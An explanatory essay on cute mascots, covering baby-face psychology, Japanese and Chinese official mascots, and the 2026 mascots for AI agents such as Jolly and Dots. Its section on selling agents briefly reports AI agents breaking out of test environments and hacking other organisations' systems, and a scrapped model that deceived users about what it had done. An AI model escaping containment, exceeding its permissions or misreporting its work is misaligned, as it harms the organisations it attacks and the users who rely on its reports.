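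The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz and others have studied how people judge baby-faced adults, who have large eyes, a small nose, a high forehead and a small chin. People think these adults are kinder, warmer and more honest than others, but also more naive and physically weaker, according to a summary of the findings in *Babyfaces, Trait Inferences, and Company Evaluations in a Public Relations Crisis* (Gorn, Jiang and Johar, 2008). Zebrowitz's explanation is that people have good reason to treat babies gently, and react the same way to adults with similar proportions.

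A baby face can affect how people are judged in court and in job applications. Zebrowitz and McDonald found in 1991 that baby-faced defendants were more likely to be convicted of negligence, such as leaving something off a tax return, than of deliberate offences. In another study that year, Zebrowitz and two colleagues found that people preferred baby-faced applicants for jobs requiring warmth and submissiveness, and mature-faced ones for jobs requiring dominance and shrewdness.

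Observers see baby-faced adults as weaker, less shrewd and less commanding, but not as less able in every way. With actual babies, the effect can be the opposite. Glocker and colleagues cite research in which adults rated cute infants as more competent than less cute ones.

### Baby-faced bosses in trouble

Gorn and colleagues tested whether a baby-faced chief executive could help a company through a scandal. They altered the eyes, eyebrows and chin in a photograph of a man to make one baby-faced version and one mature-faced version. They then showed 134 students in Hong Kong an invented news story in which this man, as head of a drug company, denied having known that its drug gave some users headaches.

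When the story said that 1% of users had headaches, students who saw the baby-faced man thought him more honest and rated the company more favorably (3.56 against 2.92 on a seven-point scale) than students who saw the mature-faced man. Both scores were below the midpoint, so the baby face only made opinions of the company less negative. When the story said that 20% of users had headaches, the advantage disappeared. The company scored slightly higher with the mature-faced man, though the difference could easily have been chance.

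Gorn and colleagues suspected that people form an impression of a face immediately and correct it only if they have attention to spare. They gave another 194 students a number to remember while they read. Students with a one-digit number dropped their preference for the baby-faced man's company when the side effects were widespread, as before. Students with a seven-digit number still preferred his company, by 3.76 to 2.96, even when 20% of users had headaches. Afterwards, 85% of them could recall that figure, so most had taken in how bad the problem was without correcting their impression. Someone who approves an AI agent's request in the middle of other work may be in a similar position.

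The advantage also depended on which other faces people had seen. Before reading the story about mild side effects, 111 students memorised photographs of six supposed criminals and their offences. In one group, the baby-faced criminals' offences were obviously deliberate, such as driving at 150 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, while the mature-faced criminals' offences were lesser ones, such as driving at 96 km/h in a 90 km/h zone. These students then preferred the company with the mature-faced boss, by 3.28 to 2.72. None of them realised that the tasks were connected. The link between a baby face and innocence therefore seems fairly easy to reverse, at least for a few minutes.

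In a final experiment, 98 students read that the company had appointed a new chief executive. If the previous chief executive had deceived customers, they thought the baby-faced man was the better choice. If the previous one had been naive, they preferred the mature-faced man and expected him to be more vigilant. The preference for the mature-faced man is less certain, because Gorn and colleagues used one-sided tests and the difference would not have been significant in a stricter two-sided test.

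The students did not think the baby-faced man knew less about business. He seemed less watchful, but no less expert.

The experiments measured students' opinions of a fictional company, and nobody had to decide whether to take the drug. The story also gave no sign whether the man's denial was true, so the results can't show whether the students who believed him were right.

### Whimsical cuteness

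A character can be cute without seeming helpless. In *So Cute I Could Eat It Up*, Nenkov and Scott (2014) introduced the term "whimsical cuteness" for cuteness that comes from humour and playfulness. They argued that babyish products make people think of vulnerability and care, which leads to restraint, while whimsical ones make people think of fun, which leads to indulgence.

In one of their four studies, people served themselves and ate more ice cream with a whimsically cute scoop than with an ordinary one. In another, people chose lowbrow films more often when their gift card had a whimsical design than when it had a babyish one. They also tested a novelty stapler, which PsyPost's *Too cute to resist* (2014) describes as an alligator. It made people think of more fun-related words than a plain stapler did, and more people said they would use it for play rather than work.

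Whimsical cuteness need not imply weakness, because a joker doesn't have to be small or in need of help. But the stapler suggests another drawback, that people may think a clownish assistant is capable and still consider it unsuitable for serious work.

A funny character may also make people less critical. Nittono and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, who had people recall experiences or read descriptions that brought on a particular emotion, then gave them a persuasive message. Amusement made people more willing to accept weak arguments, while nurturant love, the tender feeling that babies and young animals produce, made them less willing. If this applies to mascots, a babyish character might make people harder to fool, which would count against the view that babyish mascots are the more manipulative kind. But the participants weren't looking at mascots,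 and a remembered emotion may have a stronger effect than a cartoon on a screen.

Ihara and Nittono are wary of whimsical cuteness as a category because they found that researchers interpret it differently, and that some represent it with a single character or even one short sentence. Results like these may reflect the particular character more than whimsical cuteness in general.

### From faces to mascots

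A few experiments in Ihara and Nittono's review are more relevant to official mascots. In two studies of tourism mascots by Xu and colleagues (2022), people judged the cute mascots to be warmer than the others. They also judged them to be more competent in one study, but not in the other. The finding on warmth agrees with the research on faces and goodwill, but the effect on perceived ability remains uncertain.

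There is also some evidence that warm feelings spread from a cute animal to whoever is associated with it, as Riessland thought they did from Snoopy to the bank. When photographs of rented rooms included a cute pet, people thought the host was warmer and were more inclined to book. Keller and Gierl (2020) found that puppies and kittens in a gym advertisement improved people's attitude to the brand but didn't make its claims about training more believable. A mascot might likewise make people fonder of a police force or a software company without making them believe what it tells them.

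Cuteness can also make people more lenient. Septianto and Kwon (2022) told participants about a company that had done something wrong, such as raising its prices by 300% or failing to pay for overtime. People were less keen to punish the company if it had a cute logo. Participants also had a chance to cheat the company for extra money. Fewer cheated when the logo was cute, but this effect disappeared if the company had misbehaved repeatedly. Gorn's baby-faced executive similarly lost his advantage when the harm was more widespread, so cuteness helped mainly with a mild or first offence.

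Riessland's other idea, that a cartoon on a fire leaflet makes the fire less frightening, also has some support. Xiang and Park (2023) put drawings of a virus on health warnings. When the virus was a cute character, people thought the risk was lower and were less inclined to follow the advice. When the warning also had an aggressive slogan, "Let's crush it!", the effect reversed and people were more inclined to comply.

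The experiments suggest that a cute mascot will attract people and seem well-meaning. There is good evidence that infant features make a face cuter and that people expect baby-faced adults to be kind and honest, and some direct evidence that cute mascots seem warm. The experiments on whether this warmth spreads to an organisation used gyms and rented rooms, so we can only infer that it would spread to one as powerful as a police force. Most of the studies measured only opinions and intentions, so it is a further inference that people would then tell the police more or give a program more access.

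How cuteness is likely to affect judgements of ability depends on the character and the task. A babyish mascot could make an organisation seem gullible but not ignorant, and a whimsical one could make it seem unserious but not weak. Seeming gullible is the more relevant problem for an AI agent that reads email from strangers, because some of them will try to trick it. If the agent really is easy to trick, a babyish character that made users doubt its vigilance would bring their trust closer to the level that is warranted.

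## Official mascots that misled, backfired or were meant to intimidate

In the experiments on company scandals, a baby-faced boss lost his advantage when the harm was widespread. Nuclear accidents and police surveillance also affect large numbers of people, and authorities in Japan and China have used cute characters to address both. Examples include a film that misled children about plutonium, a mascot that lasted about a day, and a pair of cartoon police officers created to frighten people.

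### Pluto-kun and the plutonium drink

Plutonium is a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors and can fuel power stations or bombs. In the early 1990s, Japan's state-backed Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation wanted the public to accept plutonium as a fuel, so it made a cartoon called *Our Reliable Friend Pluto-kun*. According to Global Voices (2011), the film was meant to persuade younger people that plutonium is less dangerous than they imagine. The Duke Chronicle (1994), an American student newspaper, describes its star as a short, rosy-cheeked child in a green helmet marked "Pu", the chemical symbol for plutonium.

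Pluto-kun first appears dressed as a ghost and later compares the fear of plutonium to a fear of ghosts, which don't exist. According to a summary on the website Pink Tentacle, he regrets the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and says he hates war. He then addresses the fears that plutonium is deadly and that criminals could make a bomb from it.

Much of what he says about health is correct. Plutonium gives off alpha radiation, which can't get through skin, and the gut absorbs very little plutonium if a person swallows it. He even warns viewers not to breathe plutonium in or let it into a cut, because it can lodge in the bones and liver and keep irradiating them.

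The best-known scene undermines this warning by showing a boy who drinks plutonium and says he feels refreshed. The Duke Chronicle describes the drink as a beaker full of plutonium, while *Plutonium* (Brogden, 1994) cites a *Scientific American* report of a beer containing a gram of it. In that version, Pluto-kun tells his friend that "most of it will flush through your body". This is true, but it doesn't make the beer safe, because a small fraction of a gram can do lasting harm once it reaches the bones.

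Pluto-kun also says that nobody is known to have died from inhaling or swallowing plutonium. TokyoProgressive's *Songs for Fukushima* (2011) adds a similar claim, that no case of cancer can be traced to plutonium. Neither claim is good evidence of safety. Cancer can take decades to appear, and doctors usually can't tell what caused a particular tumour, so they could easily miss a death caused by plutonium.

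His clearest error is the claim that criminals would find it virtually impossible to build a bomb from power-reactor plutonium, because it is only about 70% pure and a weapon needs at least 93%. Brogden points out that reactor-grade plutonium can explode too, though with a small and unpredictable yield. Victor Gilinsky, a US nuclear regulator, had dismissed the reassuring view of reactor-grade plutonium as an "old notion" in a 1977 article excerpted in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, well over a decade before the corporation made this claim.

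Some of the fears Pluto-kun addressed were exaggerated. The Duke Chronicle's columnist called plutonium "absolutely the most toxic substance known to mankind", which it isn't. After police seized ten ounces of plutonium at Munich airport in 1994, some newspapers said terrorists could kill hundreds of thousands of people by putting it in a city's water. *A Perspective on the Dangers of Plutonium* (Sutcliffe, Condit and colleagues, 1995) responded to such reports. Pluto-kun's answer to this fear was that most of the plutonium would sink to the bottom of the reservoir. A sober film could have corrected these exaggerations without showing a child drinking plutonium.

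Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, wrote to the corporation's president, Takao Ishiwatari, and proposed a "Pepsi Challenge" in which Ishiwatari would drink a gram of plutonium on national television if he believed it was safe. Brogden, who reported the challenge, mentions no reply. The corporation later withdrew the film, which seems to be its only documented response to its critics.

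Pluto-kun was invented to reassure people about the nuclear industry, but after the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, the character became a reason to doubt it. Professor Yuji Ankei posted a rare copy of the film on YouTube, and other people shared it as a reminder of past propaganda. Around April Fool's Day, well-known freelance journalists included Pluto-kun in spoof tweets about an imaginary press conference.

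### The tritium character

By 2021, tanks of contaminated water took up almost all the free space at Fukushima Daiichi. A treatment system called ALPS removes most radioactive substances from the water, but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. On 13 April the government decided to dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific, starting in about two years. Fishing cooperatives protested that this was bound to damage Fukushima's reputation, according to *Ten Years of Stalling on Radioactive Water*.

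The same day, the Reconstruction Agency, which oversees rebuilding after the disaster, published a leaflet and a video that depicted tritium as a cute character. *The Release and Decay of the Japanese Radiation Mascot Tritium Chan* (Occhi, 2022) describes a pale green, rounded creature with red cheeks. Three balls on its head represent the proton and two neutrons in a tritium nucleus. Bloomberg's *Radioactive Fukushima Mascot Prompts Backlash and Apology* called the character "big-nosed" and "tadpole-like".

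The agency said it wanted to limit the harm done by rumours. It explained that radiation is a difficult subject and that illustrations would interest more people in accurate information. This was a reasonable aim, because Fukushima's fishers would lose income if shoppers avoided safe fish. But officials had also told reporters that the character was there to make the subject feel friendly, and that explanation caused the most trouble.

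On 14 April Taku Yamazoe, a member of parliament's upper house, said that tritium from a nuclear accident was not something people should feel friendly towards. He also objected that the leaflet made the water sound like waste water from any other nuclear plant. Residents told The Japan Times (2021) that the mascot did not match the reality of their situation. Others complained to the *Mainichi* newspaper that it trivialised the problem. SoraNews24 (2021) reported the accusation that the agency had tried to turn a radioactive substance into a yuru-kyara.

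Yamazoe also asked how much the publicity had cost. An official replied that the whole contract with the advertising company Dentsū was worth 307 million yen, but that the video and leaflet accounted for only a few million of it.

The agency took both down that night. Bloomberg reports that it apologised, and the agency wrote in a notice that it would revise the design in light of public comments. On 22 April it replaced the creature with the letter T. Occhi found that the revised leaflet made the same argument as before.

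That argument was much sounder than Pluto-kun's claims about bombs. The video told viewers that water containing tritium carries little health risk and is safe to drink, according to Mothership (2021). The risk depends on the amount of tritium, but its radiation is weak, and nuclear plants in other countries also release it into the sea. Yamazoe still had a point, because an ordinary plant's waste water has not touched melted fuel. The comparison with other plants is valid only if ALPS has removed the other radioactive substances.

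Occhi mainly objects that the video shows a beta particle, the radiation tritium gives off, bouncing off a person's hand, but shows no radiation once the tritium is inside the body. In the video, swallowed tritium passes through a person and a dolphin unchanged. Occhi contrasts this with a booklet from Japan's environment ministry, which says that 20% of ingested radiation stays in the body and that damaged DNA sometimes goes unrepaired. The 20% figure does not describe tritium well, because water containing tritium mixes with the rest of the body's water and leaves over several weeks. But some of the tritium decays during those weeks, and the video could have said so and still concluded that the risk was small.

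Replacing the creature with a T addressed the complaint about tone but not these complaints about content. It also showed that the creature had added little to the explanation, since a letter could replace it.

Part of the anger probably came from the effect Riessland saw in fire leaflets, where a cartoon makes the danger look milder. Fukushima's residents had lived with the aftermath of a nuclear disaster for ten years, and many felt the cartoon made light of that. Occhi also blames the industry's record. She argues that people in Japan aren't usually suspicious of local mascots but had learned to distrust official nuclear ones. On Twitter, they posted the new character next to Pluto-kun.

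The backlash shows that the character offended many people, but it may still have reassured others. People who found it helpful had little reason to complain, and nobody seems to have surveyed them before the character disappeared.

### Jingjing and Chacha

Pipo-kun's official profile presents watching people as a way of caring for them, but police in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen used cute characters to threaten people with being watched. In January 2006 they put two cartoon officers on the city's main websites, Jingjing and Chacha, whose names combine to form *jingcha*, the Chinese word for police. Time describes the pair as tiny, with friendly smiles, no noses and huge blue eyes. Users could interact with them through their blogs and automated chat systems.

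A police official told the *Beijing Youth Daily* that "the main function of Jingjing and Chacha is to intimidate", Popular Science (2006) reported. In a *Financial Times* report reproduced by China Digital Times, Chen Minli, who ran the city's internet surveillance centre, said the characters would scare off anyone tempted to break the law anonymously. A police statement in ClickZ's *Branding the Chinese Internet Police* says that the internet police had existed for a long time and were now showing themselves to the public as cartoons.

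The pair of big-eyed dolls could intimidate users without looking frightening because users knew the police were behind them. A friendly drawing may even suit constant reminders better than a stern one, because people will put up with seeing it more often. Beijing's police followed in September 2007 with cartoon officers who crossed the screen every 30 minutes on 13 large websites, on foot, by bicycle or by car, and warned users away from illegal content, according to Ben Gharbia's *Chinese cartoon cops patrolling websites*. The police described these characters as friendly, and users could click on them to reach a police site and ask for help.

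Some bloggers thought the Shenzhen police were using cute characters to hide something. One, quoted by Time (2006), accused China of trying to make censorship "palatable by putting cute faces on its online thought police". The characters could well have made surveillance more obvious while also making it look milder than it was.

Shenzhen's police said that "hazardous information" on the city's major websites fell by 60% after the characters appeared, according to a report by state news agency Xinhua, also on China Digital Times. Unlike most of the evidence on mascots, this figure concerns behaviour. But the police decided what counted as hazardous, and they had an interest in reporting success. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that users trusted the police more. They may have stopped posting, moved to other sites or had more of their posts deleted by nervous website staff.

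### Comparing the cases

| | Pluto-kun | Tritium character | Jingjing and Chacha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the message true? | Partly; wrong about bombs and misleading about drinking plutonium | Largely, with an important omission | Yes, the police were watching |
| Could people avoid the risk? | Hardly, since it came from national energy policy | Shoppers could avoid the fish; fishers could not avoid the release | They could keep quiet, but not escape surveillance |
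| Did they have a say? | Adults could vote; the film's young audience could not | The government decided over fishers' protests | No sign that the police consulted users |
| Did the character carry information or replace it? | Carried a good deal, some of it false | Added almost nothing to the leaflet | Carried one fact and few details |

Jingjing and Chacha did harm even though the information they gave was accurate. Users who had wrongly believed that they were anonymous online were better informed after seeing them, and in that narrow sense the mascots improved calibration. But they also helped the police silence people, and users who didn't know exactly what was forbidden might have avoided legal subjects to be safe.

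What people can do with a warning or a reassurance depends partly on whether they can avoid the risk. The decision at stake in the Pluto-kun video was whether Japan should build its energy supply around plutonium. The video's claim about bombs mattered more to that decision than its claim about digestion, since viewers were unlikely to be offered plutonium to drink. Shoppers could use the tritium leaflet to decide whether to buy fish from Fukushima, but its value to fishers depended entirely on whether shoppers believed it.

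The timing of the tritium character made it especially obvious that residents had no say. The agency published it on the day of the decision to release the water, too late for residents to use what they learned from it to argue for a different plan. People might have responded more calmly to the same leaflet a year earlier, at a public meeting where they could question the figures. Critics got the drawing removed within two days, but the release plan stayed in place.

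A cute character can convey serious information, including bad news. Days after the 2011 earthquake, the artist Kazuhiko Hachiya and a group of volunteers made a four-minute video about Genpatsu-kun, or "Nuclear Boy", whose stomach ache stood for the trouble at Fukushima Daiichi. Hachiya thought the television news had become too technical for many people to follow.

Opponents of nuclear power went further with Monju-kun, a parody mascot for the troubled Monju reactor. *Monju-kun* (Manabe, 2017) describes him as a helpless and sickly boy. His creator gave him a handwritten CV on the standard Japanese form. It lists the reactor's history, and under his aspirations he says he wants everyone to know that he is dangerous. He adds that an accident could contaminate Lake Biwa, which supplies water to the Osaka and Kyoto region. As a campaign character, he was no more neutral about the reactor than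 Pluto-kun was about plutonium, but his weakness drew attention to the danger.

At the visitor centre of the Ikata nuclear plant, Occhi saw a video in which a uniformed employee explained the plant's safety features. As the employee spoke, Fukkii, a mascot based on the town's flower, whirled around the screen with its petals spinning like helicopter blades. At one point Fukkii said the explanation was boring.

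## The cute characters now given to AI assistants

In the late 1990s, long before AI agents existed, Microsoft added Clippy to its Office programs. Clippy was an animated paperclip with large eyes that popped up to offer help. Many users found it more annoying than helpful, as Sataua (2026) recalls in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*. Clippy could do little harm because it only gave advice about a document, while the characters that appeared in 2026 belong to software that can write the document and email it.

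Microsoft tried again with Mico, a mascot for its AI assistant Copilot, but withdrew it within a few months of announcing it, according to Il Post's *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026). The withdrawal doesn't prove that users disliked Mico, since companies drop features for many reasons. Niall and John argued in *From Microsoft Mico to Apple's Little Finder Guy* (June 2026) that a mascot needs more than cuteness, and advised designers to think of creating one as hiring a person.

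### Clawd, a crab for programmers

Anthropic's mascot is an orange pixel crab called Clawd. Sam McAllister, an employee, made it in 2024 by writing code with Claude, the company's AI model, and used it to demonstrate product features. Developers liked the crab, and it became the mascot of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This history comes from 凤凰网's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

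Anthropic gives away Clawd merchandise at developer events but doesn't use the character in consumer marketing. Fans can also buy unofficial versions on Etsy, where one seller was asking $148.23 for a plush crab about 24 cm tall.

Clawd's retro style and punning name make it more humorous than babyish. Its audience also differs from Jolly's. Programmers who let Claude Code change a program can usually read and test the changes, which gives them ways to judge the agent besides its mascot.

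### Muse and Jolly

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse in the United States, an agent designed for people with no technical experience. Most of what it does is free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app.

Users decide which apps Muse can connect to and whether it can only read their email or also send it. Meta says Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does on the internet. For purchases, a payment service can generate a single-use card number to keep the user's real card details hidden.

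Jolly arrived about two weeks after Muse. Sataua describes it as a fuzzy, customisable mascot with rosy cheeks. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* (Wright, 2026) compares it to a teddy bear version of Finn, the boy hero of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. Jolly has the large head, big eyes and plump body that Il Post points out, which makes it a fairly clear case of baby schema.

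bdnews24's *Cute AI mascots* (2026) compares a device called the Muse Charm to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped Japanese toy with a digital pet that its owner has to feed and clean up after. With Muse, the creature on the screen handles the owner's errands instead.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that at launch users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates. So someone who picks a plain avatar may still have a chatty agent.

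Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design. But Mona Sarantakos, a Meta executive whom Il Post quotes, has explained why Muse has an avatar and a personality. When she and her colleagues began having long exchanges with the agent, it felt very strange to be talking to a logo or a corporate entity. This is a sensible reason to give an agent a character, but it doesn't explain the rosy cheeks, since a character that isn't cute, such as a middle-aged butler, would have solved the same problem.

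### Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026 at its annual developer conference in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", but Wright reports that OpenAI trained them to refuse certain sensitive tasks, such as changing passwords or moving money between accounts.

Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The journalist Casey Newton tested one called Kicker, which looked like a pillowy blue cloud. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Kicker turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill out an insurance form by finding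 Newton's lease and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed, although his testing was limited.

At first, only customers on some of the more expensive plans could use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager.

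The characters that Il Post saw at the launch were a cloud, a frog, a cone and a heart. Dots come in bright colours, and some wear berets, bow ties or glasses. OpenAI told Sataua that its designers had worked with outside partners and tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and various textures. They drew partly on Codex Pets, an earlier feature of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. They wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work as Clippy did.

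Dots look less like infants than Jolly does. A fuzzy cone with a bow tie is closer to the whimsical cuteness of the alligator stapler, so experiments on baby faces are a poorer guide to how people will react to it. Users don't have to pick a character or a name to get started.

### Which parts give users information

OpenAI gives two practical reasons for the characters. Names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and animations show when an agent is working.

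Knowing whose agent has just edited a file is useful in an office where colleagues have their own dots. It matters much less at home, because each user can create only one personal dot. (Muse users can have several agents.) Even in an office, a label such as "Invoices" would be more informative than "Todd", one of the names OpenAI used at the launch. But people can recognise pictures at a glance, as children do with the Pipo-kun stickers that help them find a safe house.

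The animations are more valuable because someone about to correct a spreadsheet needs to know whether an agent is still changing it. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that the user can pause the agent if it is busy when it shouldn't be. But a spinning wheel could convey the same thing, so this is a reason to animate the symbol, not to make it cute.

An animation of a busy dot also doesn't show what the dot is doing or what it has permission to do. Users need plainer parts of the software for that. Meta says Muse shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can write for their dots and a separate check before a dot acts.

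Designers could make the characters more informative. For example, a dot could carry an envelope only while it had permission to send email, which would remind its owner of that permission every time they opened the app. The cues OpenAI described to Sataua concern identity and activity, not permission.

A familiar character is also weak evidence of who sent a message, because anyone can copy a drawing. Spotify and GitHub posted their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services worked with Muse. They meant no harm, but a fraudster could do the same. In late October, OpenAI began letting some users exchange texts with their dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot can exchange texts only with its owner, a rule that offers some protection against impostors.

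### Selling agents to worried customers

Many of the people these companies want to sell agents to are afraid of AI. In an online Morning Consult survey of 1,300 consumers for The Wall Street Journal, more than half agreed that AI is an existential threat to society, and nearly 70% worried that it would replace jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

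These polls don't measure how people feel about handing an inbox to an agent. Someone may fear for their job and still want help with email. A Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites is closer to the decision Muse users face. In that survey, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% said they would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it took their taste and past purchases into account. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and some may change their minds once friends use an agent without trouble.

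AI companies were also advertising much more. According to 凤凰网, the research firm MediaRadar estimated that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity had spent $936 million on US advertising for AI products since 2023. They spent more than half of that in the first eight months of 2026, an average of at least $58 million a month, compared with at most $13 million a month over the previous three years. The estimate stops at the end of August, before Jolly or Dots appeared, so it shows how hard the companies were competing for customers but not what they spent on mascots.

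Meta has another reason to want Muse users to relax about shopping. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI earns subscription fees from Dots, so it benefits when people find them useful enough to keep paying.

OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people. In the previous months, its agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. On 28 September, the day before the Dots launch, the company announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. Among other problems, the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. At the conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives stressed that Dots would use an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned, meaning that it behaved more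 as its developers and users intended.

OpenAI's designers could hardly have tried out all those shapes and textures overnight, so the order of the two announcements is not evidence that the company created the characters to distract from the scrapped model. Wright claims more broadly that the sweet name and appearance "seem engineered to contrast" with the reputation OpenAI's agents had earned over several months. That is possible, but Wright bases the claim on how the characters look, and OpenAI might have chosen the same look even without that reputation.

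The reason for scrapping the model matters more to users than the date. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, an animation that correctly showed it working won't reveal that the report is false, so the user has to check the result.

### Only marketing?

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who runs a public relations firm, told Sataua that the mascots are "entirely marketing". He thinks they exist so that journalists will write that Meta has given AI a cute face.

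Meta promotes Jolly heavily. A life-size Jolly danced with visitors at the company's Connect conference in September and, according to InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), helped Zuckerberg demonstrate Muse. Meta then put the character on billboards and in television commercials. In online advertisements, Jolly wears a headband as a fitness assistant or headphones when helping with shopping. OpenAI also expects to use the Dots characters in its advertising.

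Branding experts who approve of the mascots describe them much as Zitron does. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant, told The Wall Street Journal that people find it hard to fear something cute and easier to trust something friendly, and that they accept things they have named. Cheryl Berman, who worked on advertising for Ronald McDonald and Tony the Tiger, said that a character can set a brand apart from similar products and turn an abstract technology into a friend people recognise. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, made the more modest point to Sataua that it is easier to ask whether someone has met Dots than to explain what an AI agent is, just as people prefer "Roomba" to "autonomous robotic vacuum".

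*Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's summary that the companies want their assistants to be "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy". A good drawing can make an assistant approachable and distinct, but whether it is trustworthy depends on how it is engineered.

Still, "entirely" goes too far. The animations give users information, even if a duller symbol could too. Clawd began as one employee's project, and Anthropic keeps it out of consumer advertising, although free merchandise for developers is a form of marketing. Sarantakos's remark about how strange it is to talk to a logo is also about using the product, not selling it.

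In *POV*, Kevin Walker, the chief creative officer of the design studio Buck, offers another reason that isn't about sales. He connects the mascots to the human instinct to find faces in everything. If users will imagine somebody behind the messages anyway, a company may as well give them a suitable picture. That doesn't settle whether a toylike character is suitable for software that handles contracts and credit cards.

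### Adults with toys

Other critics find the characters condescending. Fear (2026) makes that complaint as an adult user in *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, while the campaign group Fairplay is worried about children. OpenAI restricts personal dots to people aged 18 and over, so its fuzzy characters are officially for adults.

People who feel patronised may well trust a product less, as many of Fukushima's residents seem to have done when the Reconstruction Agency explained tritium with a cartoon. Cuteness would make such people warier of an AI assistant, perhaps more than it deserves. The reaction probably varies with culture and taste, since many Japanese banks have put cartoon animals on adults' cards. Making the character optional partly solves this problem, because adults who dislike it can do without it.

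### Apple's greyer assistant

Apple has chosen a plainer look for its assistant, Siri. In September 2026 its chief executive, John Ternus, said that the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend", which is almost the opposite of what Berman recommends. bdnews24, retelling a report in The Independent, describes the updated Siri as simpler, greyer and resistant to long conversations.

Siri's tendency to keep conversations short may matter more than the colour. Sarantakos wanted a character for Muse because long exchanges with a logo felt odd, and short exchanges largely avoid that problem. But someone who wants to talk through a complicated plan may find Siri less helpful.

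Apple has used a cute character to sell a computer but keeps its assistant plain. In the past year it has promoted a cheap laptop, the MacBook Neo, with a little figure that Il Post calls Lil Finder Guy. The Tokyo police make a similar distinction when they allow Pipo-kun on balloons but not on a summons.

Siri's plainness is also a marketing choice, and it could mislead people. Some users will take a sober grey design as a sign of competence or good security, but it is no better evidence of either than Jolly's rosy cheeks are.

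## Whether cute AI characters make people less wary

Research on earlier robots, avatars and voice assistants gives companies some reason to think that characters like Jolly and Dots will calm nervous customers. People usually find cute machines friendlier and less intimidating than plain ones, but they don't always trust them more. There is very little evidence about whether cuteness makes people more willing to use a machine.

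Most of the studies measured feelings and opinions, which can change without any change in behaviour. For example, someone might stop finding a household robot creepy but still not let it use the stove.

### Owners who find their assistants cute

Yim, Cui and Walsh (2023), in *The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents*, surveyed people who already used AI agents. Users who found their agent cute, whether babyish or whimsical, were more attached to it and more likely to think it had good intentions towards them. The more attached users were more satisfied and more inclined to use the agent often and buy what it recommended. The survey came out three years before Muse and Dots, so none of its users had agents like these two.

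Yim and colleagues analysed the survey answers with structural equation modelling. Researchers using this method draw a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, here from cuteness to trust and from trust to attachment. Software then estimates how strong each arrow would have to be to reproduce the correlations in the survey. If no set of strengths comes close, something is wrong with the diagram, but a close match doesn't show that the arrows point the right way.

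Suppose, using invented numbers, that cuteness and trust have a correlation of 0.5, and trust and attachment have a correlation of 0.6. If cuteness leads to attachment only by way of trust, the correlation between cuteness and attachment should be

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Suppose instead that attachment leads to trust and trust makes the agent seem cuter. The predicted correlation is again 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the survey would fit both diagrams equally well. The second diagram is quite plausible, because good service might make an agent seem cuter, just as bad news about a child makes the child's face seem less cute.

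A survey of users also leaves out everyone who was too wary to become a user, and those are the people Meta and OpenAI most need to persuade.

Yu and Liu (2024), in *Adorable interactions*, randomly assigned 284 people in China to watch one of three videos of a voice assistant. The device was an ordinary speaker, a speaker with a pair of eyes, or a catlike speaker with ears and big round eyes. All three had the same functions. People who rated their device as cuter were much more inclined to use it (a correlation of 0.63).

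However, this correlation is between people's ratings and does not compare the videos. By the study's figures, the choice of video accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how cute people found the device. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between viewers. Someone who loves gadgets, for example, might find any of the three cute and want to use it. One of the three cuteness questions also asked whether the device was "very likable". A fairer test would have compared how much people wanted to use the cat and the ordinary speaker, but Yu and Liu did not report that comparison. They accept that their correlations may be spurious.

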